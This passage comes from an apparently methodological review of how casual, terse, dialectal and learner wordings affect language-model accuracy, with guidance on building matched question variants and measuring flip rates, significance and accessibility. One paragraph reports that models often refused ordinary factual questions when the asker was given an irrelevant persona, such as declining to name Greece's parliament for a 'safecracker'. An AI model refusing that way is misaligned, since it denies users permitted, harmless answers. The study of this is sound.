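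That figure comes from learner English; the corresponding figure for regional dialects was 12.5 points. Both appear to be averages over several varieties, and a single variety could lower scores more. Newfoundland English, for example, lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 22.8 points on WinoGrande, a test in which the model chooses which of two words fits a gap in a sentence. On the same test, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 91.1% to an average of 44.8% across the ten learner varieties at the lower level of skill, which matches the 46.3 points. Guessing would give about 50%, yet all seven models averaged less than that on the learner versions. Models that merely found the English difficult should have done no worse than guessing, so many of the rewritten items may no longer have had a clear right answer, although models that chose neither word would also score below 50%. Other evidence suggests that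 some rewrites changed the meaning. In one of the paper's examples, "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" becomes "Joe has twice many car Robert", and human annotators judged that about one in six of the rewrites that the checking model accepted had done so.

The three benchmarks that mainly test knowledge (MMLU, ARC and TruthfulQA) are closer to plain factual questions. On these, scores fell by an average of 1.3 points for dialects and 10.9 points for learner English. Dialect and register overlap, since "ain't" is both a feature of some dialects and a mark of casual speech. Matthiessen treats them as distinct in principle but with fuzzy boundaries.

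Askers can also state their identity outright. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on five sets of factual questions, putting a description of the asker before each otherwise unchanged question. Some descriptions suited the question, such as a trainee in biological rhythms asking about a pioneer of the field, while others were random, such as an aspiring shipbroker. With random descriptions, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on biomedical research questions fell from 40.2% to 18.1%. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, its accuracy fell from 87.6% to 60.0%, while the other five models all moved by less than 1.3 points.

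Many of these losses were refusals. The researchers examined 2,000 cases in which a random description had changed whether the answer was right, and in 868 of them the model responded that it didn't know. One model refused to name the country whose parliament is called the "Vouli" (Greece) because the asker was described as a safecracker. This effect comes from what askers say about themselves, which a formal or casual question need not include.

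Typing errors are separate from register, because they are accidental and happen in formal writing too. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) varied the two separately in translation prompts. A spelling variant began "Tranzlate dhiss", and a casual one asked for a "version of this pls". Across six models, realistic spelling errors lowered translation quality most, while casual or simplified phrasing made no significant difference. Their stronger "register" variant was terse as well as casual, with a clipped command that began "change lang" and used an arrow between the two languages.

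The errors in that study were in the instruction, not in the text to be translated. In a question, an error can change the word that determines the answer. "Capital of austrlia" is easy to read, but someone who means Australia and types "capital of austria" has asked a different question, and the correct answer is Vienna.

### A messy example

Real messages can mix all of these:

> hey mate im 12 wots teh capital of australia pls

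Halliday's contrast suggests that register covers the parts that would change with the situation, for example if the same child had to ask the question in a letter to an embassy.

| Part | In the letter | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| "hey", lower case, no question mark | Would change | Register |
| "mate" | Would probably go | Register, but also a hint of dialect |
| "im 12" | The fact could stay, as "I am 12" | Stated identity, in casual form |
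| "wots" | Would change if deliberate | Casual spelling or a spelling error |
| "teh" | Could happen again | Typing error |
| "pls" | Would become "please" | Politeness, in casual form |

"Wots" is the hardest to classify. A child may write it for fun, which is a choice of register, or because they don't know the standard spelling, which is an error. The text is the same in both cases, so a model can't tell them apart, and a researcher needs a rule, such as allowing only common casual spellings like "whats".

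"Pls" is a polite word with a casual spelling. Removing it makes the question less polite, and replacing it with "please" makes it more formal. To compare registers at the same level of politeness, a researcher could use "pls" in the casual wording and "please" in the formal one, or leave the word out of both.

Removing the identity, the typing error, the dialect word and the politeness leaves "hey whats the capital of australia". This is tidier than some real messages, but it isn't unrealistic, since most of the WhatsApp messages that Eltigani and colleagues coded had no spelling errors either.

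## How to build a variant set that changes only the wording

Comparing a model's accuracy on formal and casual questions that people have already asked does not isolate the effect of register, because people ask formal and casual questions about different things. If the formal ones come from law exams and the casual ones from chats about football, a difference in accuracy may come from the subjects.

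Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, compared 369,837 different questions from 13 datasets. They had a language model label each question for features that can confuse human readers, such as negation or vagueness. They then put six paraphrases of each question to GPT-4o and called the question risky if at least four of the answers were wrong.

Some of the results seem to contradict each other. Questions with several subordinate clauses had 1.76 times the odds of falling into a riskier category, yet a higher number of clauses lowered the odds, and so did greater length. This is probably because the datasets differ in more than phrasing. Some questions come with a passage that contains the answer, which makes them easy. It also makes them long, because Watson and colleagues describe length as that of the question and its context together. Only 8.0% of these questions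 were risky, compared with 44.5% of the questions with neither a passage nor options. Among the questions with neither, risk rose with length, whereas in the pooled data it fell.

They also weighted the questions so that those with and without a feature matched on dataset and on the other features. Complex clauses still raised the share of risky questions by 8 to 10 percentage points. But weighting can't correct for something nobody measured, such as how obscure the fact is. "What is the capital of Australia?" needs one clause, while a question about a minor treaty may need two more to identify the treaty. Five features, including negation, had too few comparable questions for an estimate.

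Watson and colleagues call their study primarily observational and point out that some features of a query can't be changed without changing its meaning. For example, one of their vague queries, "Tell me about Tesla", can't be made specific without becoming a different request. Their results may help predict which questions will get wrong answers. To measure the effect of phrasing, a researcher has to vary the wording while asking for the same fact.

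### Choosing the facts

Each fact needs one answer that stays the same throughout the study. "Who is the prime minister of Australia?" fails because the answer changes, and "How long is the Murray River?" fails because sources disagree. Facts of moderate difficulty are the most useful, since a fact that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, whatever the wording, can't show any effect.

Keeping only the facts that the model gets right in the original wording biases the result toward a drop in accuracy. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 40, getting 10 of those right. The researcher keeps the 70 it answered correctly. If the model still has a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly on the reworded questions, it will get about 62 or 63 of the 70 right, and accuracy will seem to fall by about 11 points although neither wording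 is harder. Choosing facts by how well other models do on them avoids this.

Newly written questions have an advantage over those from a public benchmark, whose original wording may be in the model's training data. A model that has memorized the original may do worse on any rewording, whatever its register.

### Writing the wordings

There are six common ways to produce wordings, each with its own typical fault.

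| Method | Strength | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| People write them | Closest to what people really type | Slow, and each writer has habits |
| Hand-made templates ("whats the capital of [country]") | The same change for every fact | One odd phrase affects the whole set |
| Rule-based edits | Change one feature and can be repeated exactly | Blind to meaning: removing apostrophes turns "we're" into "were" |
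| Back-translation (into another language and back) | Varied wording with little effort | No control over register, and details can drift |
| Style instructions to a model | Cheap, and can target a register | The model may add, drop or correct something |
| Persona prompts (asking a model to write as a particular person) | Very varied | The researcher doesn't choose which features change |

*perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a tool from IBM Research that offers several of these methods. The tool applies one of 68 changes per call. One rule contracts "do not" to "don't", and another removes common grammatical words but keeps question words and negations. Users can choose the language for back-translation, and Tran notes that more distant languages change the meaning more.

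The tool also has a register setting, which has a language model rewrite the text in a formal, casual, academic, legal or childlike style. Unlike the rules, this setting may give a different result each time. Another setting asks for a free paraphrase, which, according to the catalog, "is confounded, since paraphrasing can also improve accuracy." A rewrite may make an awkward phrase clearer but also introduce changes that hurt, and an average near zero would hide both effects. The same problem applies to the register setting, because the model also rephrases the question when it changes the style.

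Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, describe in detail how to instruct a rewriter. They paired each of 500 medical exam questions once with its correct answer and once with a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote every pair in four registers, producing 4,000 variants for about $20. The prompt for each register had four parts: a description of the style, an example with a correct answer, an example in which a wrong answer stayed wrong, and strict rules. Without the wrong-answer example, the model silently corrected the medical mistakes while rewriting.

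Their paper shows one question in all four registers:

| Register | Wording |
|---|---|
| Textbook | What is the most frequently encountered etiology of right-sided heart failure? |
| Patient | My dad was told he has right-sided heart failure, what usually causes it? |
| Clinical note | Most common etiology R-sided HF? |
| Colloquial | ok so what actually causes right side heart failure lol |

The colloquial version omits the word "most". The most common cause of right-sided heart failure is left-sided heart failure, but chronic lung disease can also cause it. Answering "chronic lung disease" is therefore wrong for the textbook question but defensible for the colloquial one. The patient version keeps "usually" but mentions the asker's sick father, so it also changes the information the model has about the asker.

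Persona prompts give the researcher even less control. Truong and colleagues combined 100 character descriptions with 12 attributes, such as an age group or level of education, and asked a model to rephrase texts as each of the 1,200 resulting personas. One story says that a neighbor's daughter bought a house "last October" and is now in Shanghai. A rewrite changes these details to "a while back" and "China". The question they print with the story doesn't depend on either detail, but a question about the month or the city would no longer be answerable.

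### Checking that the question is still the same

Every wording has to pass two tests: it asks the same question, and it is in the register it is meant to represent. Researchers often give this job to an LLM judge. The judges in the medical study answered nine yes-or-no questions about each rewrite, in four groups:

- Content: the rewrite has the same topic and the same core question, and adds no facts.
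- Truth of the answer: a correct answer is still correct, a wrong one is still wrong, and there is no new hedging.
- Register: the tone fits, and a typical reader of that register would believe that one of their own wrote it.
- Fluency: the text is coherent and doesn't sound forced.

The judges had instructions to lean toward "no" in unclear cases, and they came from different companies than the rewriting model, which reduces the risk that a judge favors its own style. A judge could still easily pass the colloquial question about heart failure, because its topic and general intent haven't changed. A stricter test is whether every correct answer to one wording also correctly answers the other.

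Judges also differ in strictness. Given the same cutoff, GPT-5 Nano flagged 120 of 300 wrong-answer rewrites as unfaithful and Grok 4.3 flagged one. Mishra and colleagues handled this well by repeating their analysis without the flagged items, using each judge's flags alone and then both together. The result barely changed.

Tran's own test of *perturber* shows that a judge can be lenient. Llama-3.3-70B compared 313 pairs of original and edited texts. On average, it accepted 67% of the edits meant to preserve the meaning and 15% of those meant to change the content, so it could distinguish the two kinds. But it also accepted a rewrite that turns "What is the capital of France" into a question beginning "Why did the capital of France", and "Paris" can hardly be the answer to that. The percentages are rough because the test used only six source texts.

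Tran pairs the judge with edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one text into the other. Edit distance shows when the rewrites barely differ from the originals, in which case a high pass rate means little.

Some researchers check paraphrases with a similarity score, which a model computes from numerical representations of the original and the paraphrase. Watson and colleagues kept paraphrases that scored at least 0.85. Similarity scores are a weak check on test questions, because "Which of these is a mammal?" and "Which of these is not a mammal?" share nearly all their words and can score as nearly identical. A strict cutoff may also reject good terse and casual wordings because they look too different from the original.

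People should therefore read at least a sample. Annotators nearly always agreed with the automatic check that Faghih and colleagues used, but they might agree less often on terse wordings, which leave more for the reader to fill in.

### What happens when rewrites fail

Throwing out failed rewrites can distort the result, because hard questions tend to contain more details that a rewrite can lose. Suppose a set has 100 easy and 100 hard questions, and that casual wording has no effect on the easy ones but lowers accuracy on the hard ones by 10 points:

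| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original wording | 90% | 50% |
| Accuracy on the casual wording | 90% | 40% |
| Casual rewrites that pass the check | 90 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

Casual wording lowers accuracy over all 200 questions by 5 points, from 70% to 65%. But accuracy on the 130 surviving rewrites is 74.6%, so a researcher who compares this with the 70% for all the originals will wrongly conclude that casual wording helps. Comparing the surviving rewrites with their own originals shows a drop of 3.1 points, from 77.7% to 74.6%. This drop is in the right direction but too small, because hard questions make up less than a third of the 130.

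Weighting can correct this. If $N_z$ of the $N$ original questions are at difficulty level $z$, and $\Delta_z$ is the gap among the survivors at that level, the corrected gap is

$$\Delta = \sum_z \frac{N_z}{N}\,\Delta_z,$$

which here is half of 0 plus half of 10, or 5 points. Truong and colleagues applied a correction of this kind, sorting questions into ten levels by how well the models did on them on average. They needed it because their rewriting model could refuse a text it couldn't rephrase, and because a checking model then removed rewrites that had lost the answer.

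The correction assumes that the hard questions that remain are similar to the ones that were dropped. Repairing failed rewrites by hand avoids that assumption and is practical for a few hundred facts.

### Keeping everything else fixed

Once the wordings pass, the researcher puts each one into the same template, with the same options in the same order and the same decoding settings. Hu and colleagues sent only the question stem to the rewriter, then reattached the options and answer instructions unchanged. Order matters even when no word changes. When they moved the question ahead of its background information, accuracy on three sets of arithmetic problems fell by 1.5 to 2.5 points on average.

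That leaves differences that come in with the rewriting itself. Each of these controls deals with one of them:

| Control | What it separates from register |
|---|---|
| A neutral rewrite | Damage from rewriting, and memory of the original |
| Matched length | The effect of a longer or shorter question |
| Several wordings per register | One unlucky phrase |
| A second rewriting model | One model's idea of what "casual" means |
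| Single-feature edits | Other features that changed at the same time |
| Running the same prompt twice | Repeat noise |

The neutral rewrite is the most important variant because it separates the effect of register from the effect of rewriting. Suppose a model scores 80% on the original questions, 76% on neutral rewrites and 74% on casual ones. Neutral rewriting alone lowers the score by 4 points, so register accounts for only 2 of the 6 points lost on the casual versions. Truong and colleagues used a rewrite in Standard American English for this purpose. The neutral and casual versions have to come from the same rewriter and pass the same checks, or the comparison will mix register with the quality of the rewriting.

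Length needs attention because models tend to exaggerate a style. When Hu and colleagues asked for a casual, speech-like style, the average question grew from 41.4 words to 68.7. It also gained about eight fillers such as "um", and its sentences ran together with commas. Their concise style cut the average to 25.8 words. A researcher can set a word limit for casual and formal wordings. A terse wording is short by definition, so the best option is to report its length and what was cut.

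Changing one feature at a time helps to show which part of a style matters. Hu and colleagues added about nine fillers to otherwise unchanged questions, and in a separate test deleted the fillers from casual rewrites. If fillers explained the whole loss on casual wording, adding them should reproduce the loss and deleting them should undo it. They deleted the fillers with a fixed rule because a language model might also have rephrased the question.

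Repeating a study with a second rewriting model can support the average result while casting doubt on the results for individual models. Mishra and colleagues repeated part of their study with rewrites by Gemini 3 Flash. The average effect of register was similar (0.079, against 0.095 with Claude's rewrites, on a scale explained below), but for Llama-3-8B it shrank from 0.104 to 0.012. The repeat used only 100 facts, so the difference may be due to chance, but neither figure alone is enough to judge how sensitive Llama-3-8B is to register.

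### Comparing within each question

With everything else fixed, the researcher compares each variant with the original wording of the same question. Let $y_{i,0}$ be 1 if the model gets question $i$ right in its original wording and 0 if not, and let $y_{i,v}$ be the same for the variant. The accuracy gap, in percentage points, is

$$\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(y_{i,0}-y_{i,v}\right).$$

Recording the result for each question as well as the overall score shows changes that cancel out. In Tran's preview of a larger study, one *perturber* rule swapped words that people often confuse, such as "off" for "of". Across 1,172 school science questions, accuracy fell by less than a percentage point on average, yet around fifty answers changed on each model.

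The medical study shows how much matched facts matter. Mishra and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell correct answers from wrong ones in textbook wording, then tested it on other facts in all four registers. They measured the chance that the probe scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect), not how often the models answer correctly. Averaged over four small models, this chance was 0.775 for textbook wording and 0.095 lower for the other three registers, with clinical notes the worst. It fell by 0.21 when they moved the probe to questions from a different medical exam. If they had compared textbook questions from one exam with casual questions from the other, they could have mistaken an effect of the exam for a large effect of register.

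The design has a flaw that other studies of question wording can avoid by leaving the answers unchanged. Claude rewrote the answers along with the questions and tended to make the correct answers longer. Word count alone was enough to score between 0.60 and 0.77 on the rewritten registers. Mishra and colleagues argue that their comparisons are safe because the same procedure produced all the variants, but length was a stronger clue in some registers than in others, so it may account for part of the 0.095.

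### A design with 200 facts

A manageable study could use 200 facts in four registers (plain, formal, casual and terse), with three wordings of each fact per register, for a total of 2,400 prompts per model. The plain register is the neutral-rewrite control. For the plain, formal and casual registers, a person writes one wording and two rewriting models write one each, so the researcher can check whether an effect depends on the writer. The terse wordings are the plain ones in lower case, without punctuation, articles, prepositions, auxiliary verbs or possessive endings.

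For the year in which Australia's parliament first met in Canberra (1927), the rows might be:

| Register | Source | Wording | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Person | In what year did Australia's parliament first meet in Canberra? | 10 |
| Plain | Model A | Australia's parliament first met in Canberra in what year? | 9 |
| Plain | Model B | What was the year of the Australian parliament's first meeting in Canberra? | 12 |
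| Formal | Person | In which year did the Parliament of Australia first convene in Canberra? | 12 |
| Formal | Model A | In what year did the Australian Parliament first assemble in Canberra? | 11 |
| Formal | Model B | During which year did the Australian Parliament first sit in Canberra? | 11 |
| Casual | Person | hey what year did australia's parliament first meet in canberra | 10 |
| Casual | Model A | any idea what year australia's parliament first met in canberra | 10 |
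| Casual | Model B | whats the year australia's parliament first met in canberra lol | 10 |
| Terse | Rule | what year australia parliament first meet canberra | 7 |
| Terse | Rule | australia parliament first met canberra what year | 7 |
| Terse | Rule | what year australian parliament first meeting canberra | 7 |

Each row has to pass these checks before any model sees it:

- **Same answers.** Any reply that is right for the plain wording is right for this one, and would be if history had gone differently.
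- **Details kept.** The year, the country, the parliament, "first" and "Canberra" are all there.
- **No clue.** Nothing narrows down the year.
- **Right register.** A reader who doesn't know the label puts the wording in the intended register.
- **Nothing extra.** There are no typing errors, polite phrases or facts about the asker.
- **Length.** Formal and casual wordings are within three words of the plain average.
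- **Not a copy.** The wording differs from the others by more than a word or two.

A researcher would have to turn down wordings like these:

| Rejected wording | Check it fails |
|---|---|
| hey when did australia's parliament first meet | Details kept: without "in Canberra", the answer is 1901 |
| what year did they decide to move parliament to canberra | Same answers: this is a different event |
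| In which year of the 1920s did the Australian Parliament first convene in Canberra? | No clue |
| Could you please tell me in what year Australia's parliament first met in Canberra? | Nothing extra: it adds politeness |

Three additions require 200 prompts each. If the facts come from a benchmark, the researcher should include its original wording. A plain wording typed in lower case without punctuation shows how much of the casual and terse effects comes from typing style alone. Running one plain wording twice estimates how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

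For each fact, the score in a register is the share of its three wordings that the model gets right. If a model gets all three plain wordings right and two of the casual ones, the casual gap for that fact is one third. The gap for the register is the average over the 200 facts. Answers to the twelve wordings of one fact tend to be right or wrong together, so the study has 200 independent observations, not 2,400. Mishra and colleagues therefore resampled whole facts to compute their confidence intervals. Treating every prompt as independent would make the intervals too narrow.

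## Measuring the effect: accuracy, consistency and chance variation

Suppose a researcher puts the same 500 questions to a model in a plain wording and in a casual one, with these results:

| | Casual right | Casual wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain right | 310 | 40 | 350 |
| Plain wrong | 25 | 125 | 150 |
| Total | 335 | 165 | 500 |

Accuracy falls from 70% to 67%, a gap of 3.0 points. The flip rate is 13%, because 65 answers changed, 40 from right to wrong and 25 from wrong to right. The accuracy gap is much smaller than the flip rate because the gains cancel most of the losses.

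A company deciding whether to tidy up casual questions before they reach its model needs the accuracy gap, which estimates how many more right answers its users would get. The flip rate is more useful to someone with a single question, because it estimates how likely it is that the phrasing will affect whether the answer is right.

The same 500 questions give several other measures:

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
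|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | Losses minus gains, (40 − 25)/500 | 3.0 points |
| Flip rate | Losses plus gains, (40 + 25)/500 | 13% |
| Worst-case accuracy | Questions right in every wording, 310/500 | 62% |
| Best-case accuracy | Questions right in at least one wording, 375/500 | 75% |
| Consistency | Questions with the same answer in every wording | At most 87% |

The table of marks gives only an upper limit for consistency, because two wrong answers can differ. If the model answers "Sydney" to one wording and "Melbourne" to the other, both answers are marked wrong, but they are inconsistent. If the model gives two different wrong answers on 50 of the 125 questions it got wrong under both wordings, consistency is 77%. A model can also be perfectly consistent without being accurate, for example by always answering "Sydney".

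Percentages of right and wrong answers can also mislead. With the casual wording, 40 of the 350 right answers became wrong (11%) and 25 of the 150 wrong answers became right (17%). A reader who saw only those percentages might think that casual wording helps, but it reduced the number of right answers by 15.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related measure, the mismatch rate. This is the share of questions on which a model's result on the original wording differs from its most common result across all the wordings. On TruthfulQA, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% either way, but the two results differed on 23.1% of the questions. The mismatch rate differs slightly from a flip rate because it includes a third label, for replies that don't attempt an answer. Qwen-3 0.6B got essentially nothing right on SimpleQA in any wording and still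 had a mismatch rate of 9.1%, which must come from switching between wrong answers and no answer. Some of the 23.1% on TruthfulQA may also come from such switches.

### Testing whether a gap is due to chance

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks whether a gap like the 3.0 points above could be due to chance. It uses only the questions whose mark changed, because the others favor neither wording. If the two wordings are equally good, each flip is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. With $b$ losses and $c$ gains, the test statistic is

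$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(40-25)^2}{40+25} = \frac{225}{65} = 3.46,$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.06. In other words, equally good wordings would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time, which narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold.

This p-value is an approximation. The exact two-sided test computes the chance of a split at least as uneven as 40 to 25 in 65 coin tosses, which is about 0.08. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend an exact one-sided test, which would give 0.04 here. Their test looks only for losses because they were checking whether compressing a model had damaged it. A casual wording could help as well as hurt, so the two-sided test suits research on register better. A researcher should choose the test before seeing the results.

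Comparing the wordings question by question also narrows the confidence interval. In the example, the 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.1 to 6.1 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from different questions would widen it to −2.8 to 8.8 points.

The same gap can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many answers flipped:

| Losses | Gains | Gap | Flip rate | Statistic | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
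| 15 | 0 | 3.0 points | 3% | 15.0 | 0.0001 |
| 40 | 25 | 3.0 points | 13% | 3.46 | 0.06 |
| 115 | 100 | 3.0 points | 43% | 1.05 | 0.31 |

In the last row, the wording changed the mark on 215 questions, but the test shows no significant gap. A high p-value therefore shows only that the losses and gains are close to balanced, not that wording is irrelevant. Conversely, in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of models that read breast X-rays, one prompt change moved a model's accuracy by only 1.8 points, but the result was significant.

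Kübler and colleagues compared compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B with the original on about 25,000 test items and found two with similar flip rates but different changes in accuracy. One version changed 8.7% of the marks between right and wrong without changing overall accuracy. Another changed 9.0% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, a highly significant loss. They conclude that flips alone are a poor sign of damage. That is reasonable for someone choosing a compressed model, though users of the first version would still find that many individual answers had changed.

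Flips also determine how many questions a study needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap $\delta$ at the 5% level when the flip rate is $f$, the number of questions is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{7.85\,f}{\delta^2}.$$

With a flip rate of 13%, detecting a gap of 3 percentage points takes about 1,130 questions. A study with 200 questions and one wording per register could reliably detect only gaps of about 7 points or more.

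### Separating wording from repeat noise

Some of the 65 flips in the example might have happened even if the researcher had just asked the plain questions again. When Kübler and colleagues reran the original Llama model with the same command, 1.3% of the marks changed. Using different software or hardware raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%. The changes went about equally in both directions, so accuracy moved by less than 0.15 points. Repeat noise therefore has little effect on the gap on average, but it raises the flip rate and lowers worst-case accuracy. Repeat noise as high as the 7.5% that Hu and colleagues measured could account for more than half of a 13% flip rate.

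Repeating each wording makes it possible to remove the noise. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ in one wording and $q$ in another. Two answers to different wordings get different marks with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. Two answers to the same wording do so with probability $2p(1-p)$ or $2q(1-q)$, depending on the wording. Subtracting the average of those two from the first gives

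$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - \big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big] = (p-q)^2.$$

The difference is zero only if the wording leaves the chance of a right answer unchanged.

In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih and colleagues ran an experiment that allows this comparison. Four models answered 402 questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K in seven equivalent wordings, five times per wording, at a temperature of 0.7. On TruthfulQA, two answers by Qwen-3 8B to the same question got different marks 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it differed. By the formula above, the difference of 10.6 percentage points is the average of $(p-q)^2$. Its square root is 0.33, so changing the wording typically moved the chance of a right answer by about 33 percentage points. This is a root-mean-square average, which gives large changes extra weight.

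Answers to different wordings of a question disagreed significantly more than answers to repeats of the same wording in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, which got only about 1% of the questions right and so had little room to change. This is good evidence that wording has an effect beyond the chance variation between repeats, at least for these four models.

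A single answer per prompt isn't enough to separate the effect of wording from chance variation. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the choice of prompt explained 4.2% of the variation in fluency, while differences between repeated runs of a model explained 33.7%. For originality, the prompt explained 36.4% and repeated runs 10.6%. The balance between prompt and chance therefore depended heavily on what was measured, even within one study. These proportions may not hold for factual questions, because creative writing has no right answers.

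Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of test questions. Averaging repeated answers reduces only prediction noise. On a benchmark of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models' scores must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if the researcher treats the scores as independent and uses one answer per problem. Pairing the scores by problem and averaging repeated answers lowers the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

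In research on register, asking six casual wordings of a question once each takes as many queries as asking one of them six times, and it averages out the effects of individual wordings as well as the chance variation between repeated answers.

### Accessibility

Worst-case accuracy has a drawback when a study uses many wordings: each additional wording can only lower it. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) gives figures for Llama-2-70B-chat, whose replies to user queries received quality scores:

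| Number of wordings | Average worst score | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| 2 | 21.0 | 37.3 |
| 5 | 14.0 | 47.6 |
| 11 | 9.4 | 54.9 |

The same model could therefore have a worst-case score of 21 in a study with two wordings and 9 in a study with eleven.

Faghih and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from the share of wordings that the model gets right. They define the accessibility of a question $q$ as

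$$A_q = \Pr_{f \sim D_q}\big[\text{the model answers wording } f \text{ correctly}\big],$$

where $D_q$ is the range of reasonable equivalent wordings and everything else in the test stays fixed. Nobody knows how often people use each wording, so they weight their sample equally. A model that gets five of seven wordings right has an estimated accessibility of 5/7, or 0.71. Adding wordings makes this estimate more precise without pushing it in one direction.

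They then calculate two probabilities for $k$ independently chosen wordings:

$$\text{Access@}k = \mathbb{E}_q\big[1-(1-A_q)^k\big], \qquad \text{Reliable@}k = \mathbb{E}_q\big[A_q^k\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_q$ is the average over questions. Access@$k$ is the chance that at least one wording gets a right answer, and Reliable@$k$ is the chance that all of them do.

Two models can each get half of all wordings right in different ways. Model A might be right in every wording of half the questions and wrong in every wording of the rest, while Model B is right in half the wordings of every question.

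| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accessibility | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Access@2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Reliable@2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Access@5 | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| Reliable@5 | 0.5 | 0.03 |

For Model B, two tries both fail with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.75. Model B is better for someone who can recognize a right answer and is willing to rephrase, but Model A is better if nobody checks the answers, because its users at least get the same result however they ask. Both models would score about 50% on an ordinary benchmark.

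The formulas assume the tries are independent. Someone who rephrases a question in the same chat may do worse than Access@2 predicts, because the first answer is now part of the model's input and the model may repeat it.

Access@2 and Reliable@2 always add up to twice the mean accessibility, since $1-(1-a)^2+a^2 = 2a$. The older Llama-2 scores for two wordings, 21.0 and 37.3, also add up to twice the mean of 29.2, apart from rounding. If two models have the same mean, the one with the higher Access@2 therefore has a Reliable@2 that is lower by the same amount.

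Squaring an estimated accessibility overestimates Reliable@2 on average. Faghih and colleagues instead estimate it by counting pairs of different wordings. If a model answers five of seven wordings correctly, both answers are right in 10 of the 21 possible pairs, which gives 0.48, while squaring 5/7 gives 0.51.

### What the accessibility study found

Faghih and colleagues tested 18 to 21 models on each of six benchmarks: SimpleQA, TruthfulQA, GSM8K, MMLU, MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and BFCL (using software tools). They kept only questions with at least five approved wordings. This left 106 to 902 questions per benchmark, with a median of 7 to 10 wordings per question. The models answered without a separate reasoning stage.

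| Benchmark | Right in the original wording | Right in every wording | Right in at least one | Result depends on wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% | 55.0% |
| MMLU | 70.6% | 46.1% | 87.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% | 19.7% |
| MATH-500 | 84.0% | 68.9% | 93.4% | 23.6% |
| BFCL | 74.2% | 58.2% | 84.1% | 23.5% |

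Each figure is a median over models, so the columns needn't add up exactly.

The figure for SimpleQA is low because most of these models fail most of its questions in every wording, so it doesn't show that plain recall is robust to wording. Typically, a model got 6.5% of the questions right in at least one wording but only 0.5% right in all of them. Among questions that a model ever gets right, wording therefore matters more on SimpleQA than on the other benchmarks.

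The MMLU figures have the opposite problem, because a model can guess correctly. A model that picked one of the four options at random for each of seven wordings would answer 87% of the questions correctly at least once. Real models tend to repeat their guesses, so the effect is smaller, but one correct answer in seven is still weak evidence that a model knows the answer. A model is much less likely to get all seven right by luck.

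Chance variation between runs also makes some questions appear to depend on wording. When the researchers reran three models on GSM8K with greedy decoding, one of them in two modes, between 1.2% and 2.3% of the marks changed, which altered the estimated accessibility of 5.5% to 11.6% of the questions. Part of the 19.7% for GSM8K is therefore probably noise. However, a larger set of wordings would reveal failures that did not appear with the seven or eight used.

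The study covers formal and casual wordings but largely misses terse ones. To remove near-copies, the researchers discarded any rewording if the words it shared with the original made up more than 80% of the shorter text. This filter rejects any question shortened only by deleting words. For example, both words of "capital australia" appear in "What is the capital of Australia?", so the overlap is 100%. The results therefore provide little evidence about keyword queries.

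The original wording of a question can give the wrong impression of how a model handles it. On a median of 15.3% of TruthfulQA questions and 11.3% of MMLU questions, the mark on the original was the opposite of the mark on most wordings. Some answers were marked right on the original but wrong on most wordings, and others the reverse, so an overall score can look accurate even though many individual marks are unrepresentative.

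In 53% of 118 pairs of models with nearly equal mean accessibility, one model scored higher on Access@5 and the other on Reliable@5. When two means are exactly equal, such a reversal must occur at $k=2$ unless the models tie on both measures, and something similar tends to happen at $k=5$. The size of the differences is therefore more informative, and both measures differed by more than 2 points in only 11 pairs. The largest significant reversal was on MMLU, where Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same mean, but Llama 3 was 10.0 points higher on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points lower on Access@5.

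Accuracy and reliability can also move in opposite directions when developers change a model. Turning on reasoning mode in Qwen-3 8B raised its MMLU accuracy by 6.2 points but lowered by 4.4 points the share of questions it got right in every wording. Averaged over six sizes of Qwen-3, reasoning mode improved accessibility on 20% of GSM8K questions and worsened it on 7%. The 7% is hard to interpret because simply rerunning Qwen-3 8B worsened accessibility on 5.3% of questions.

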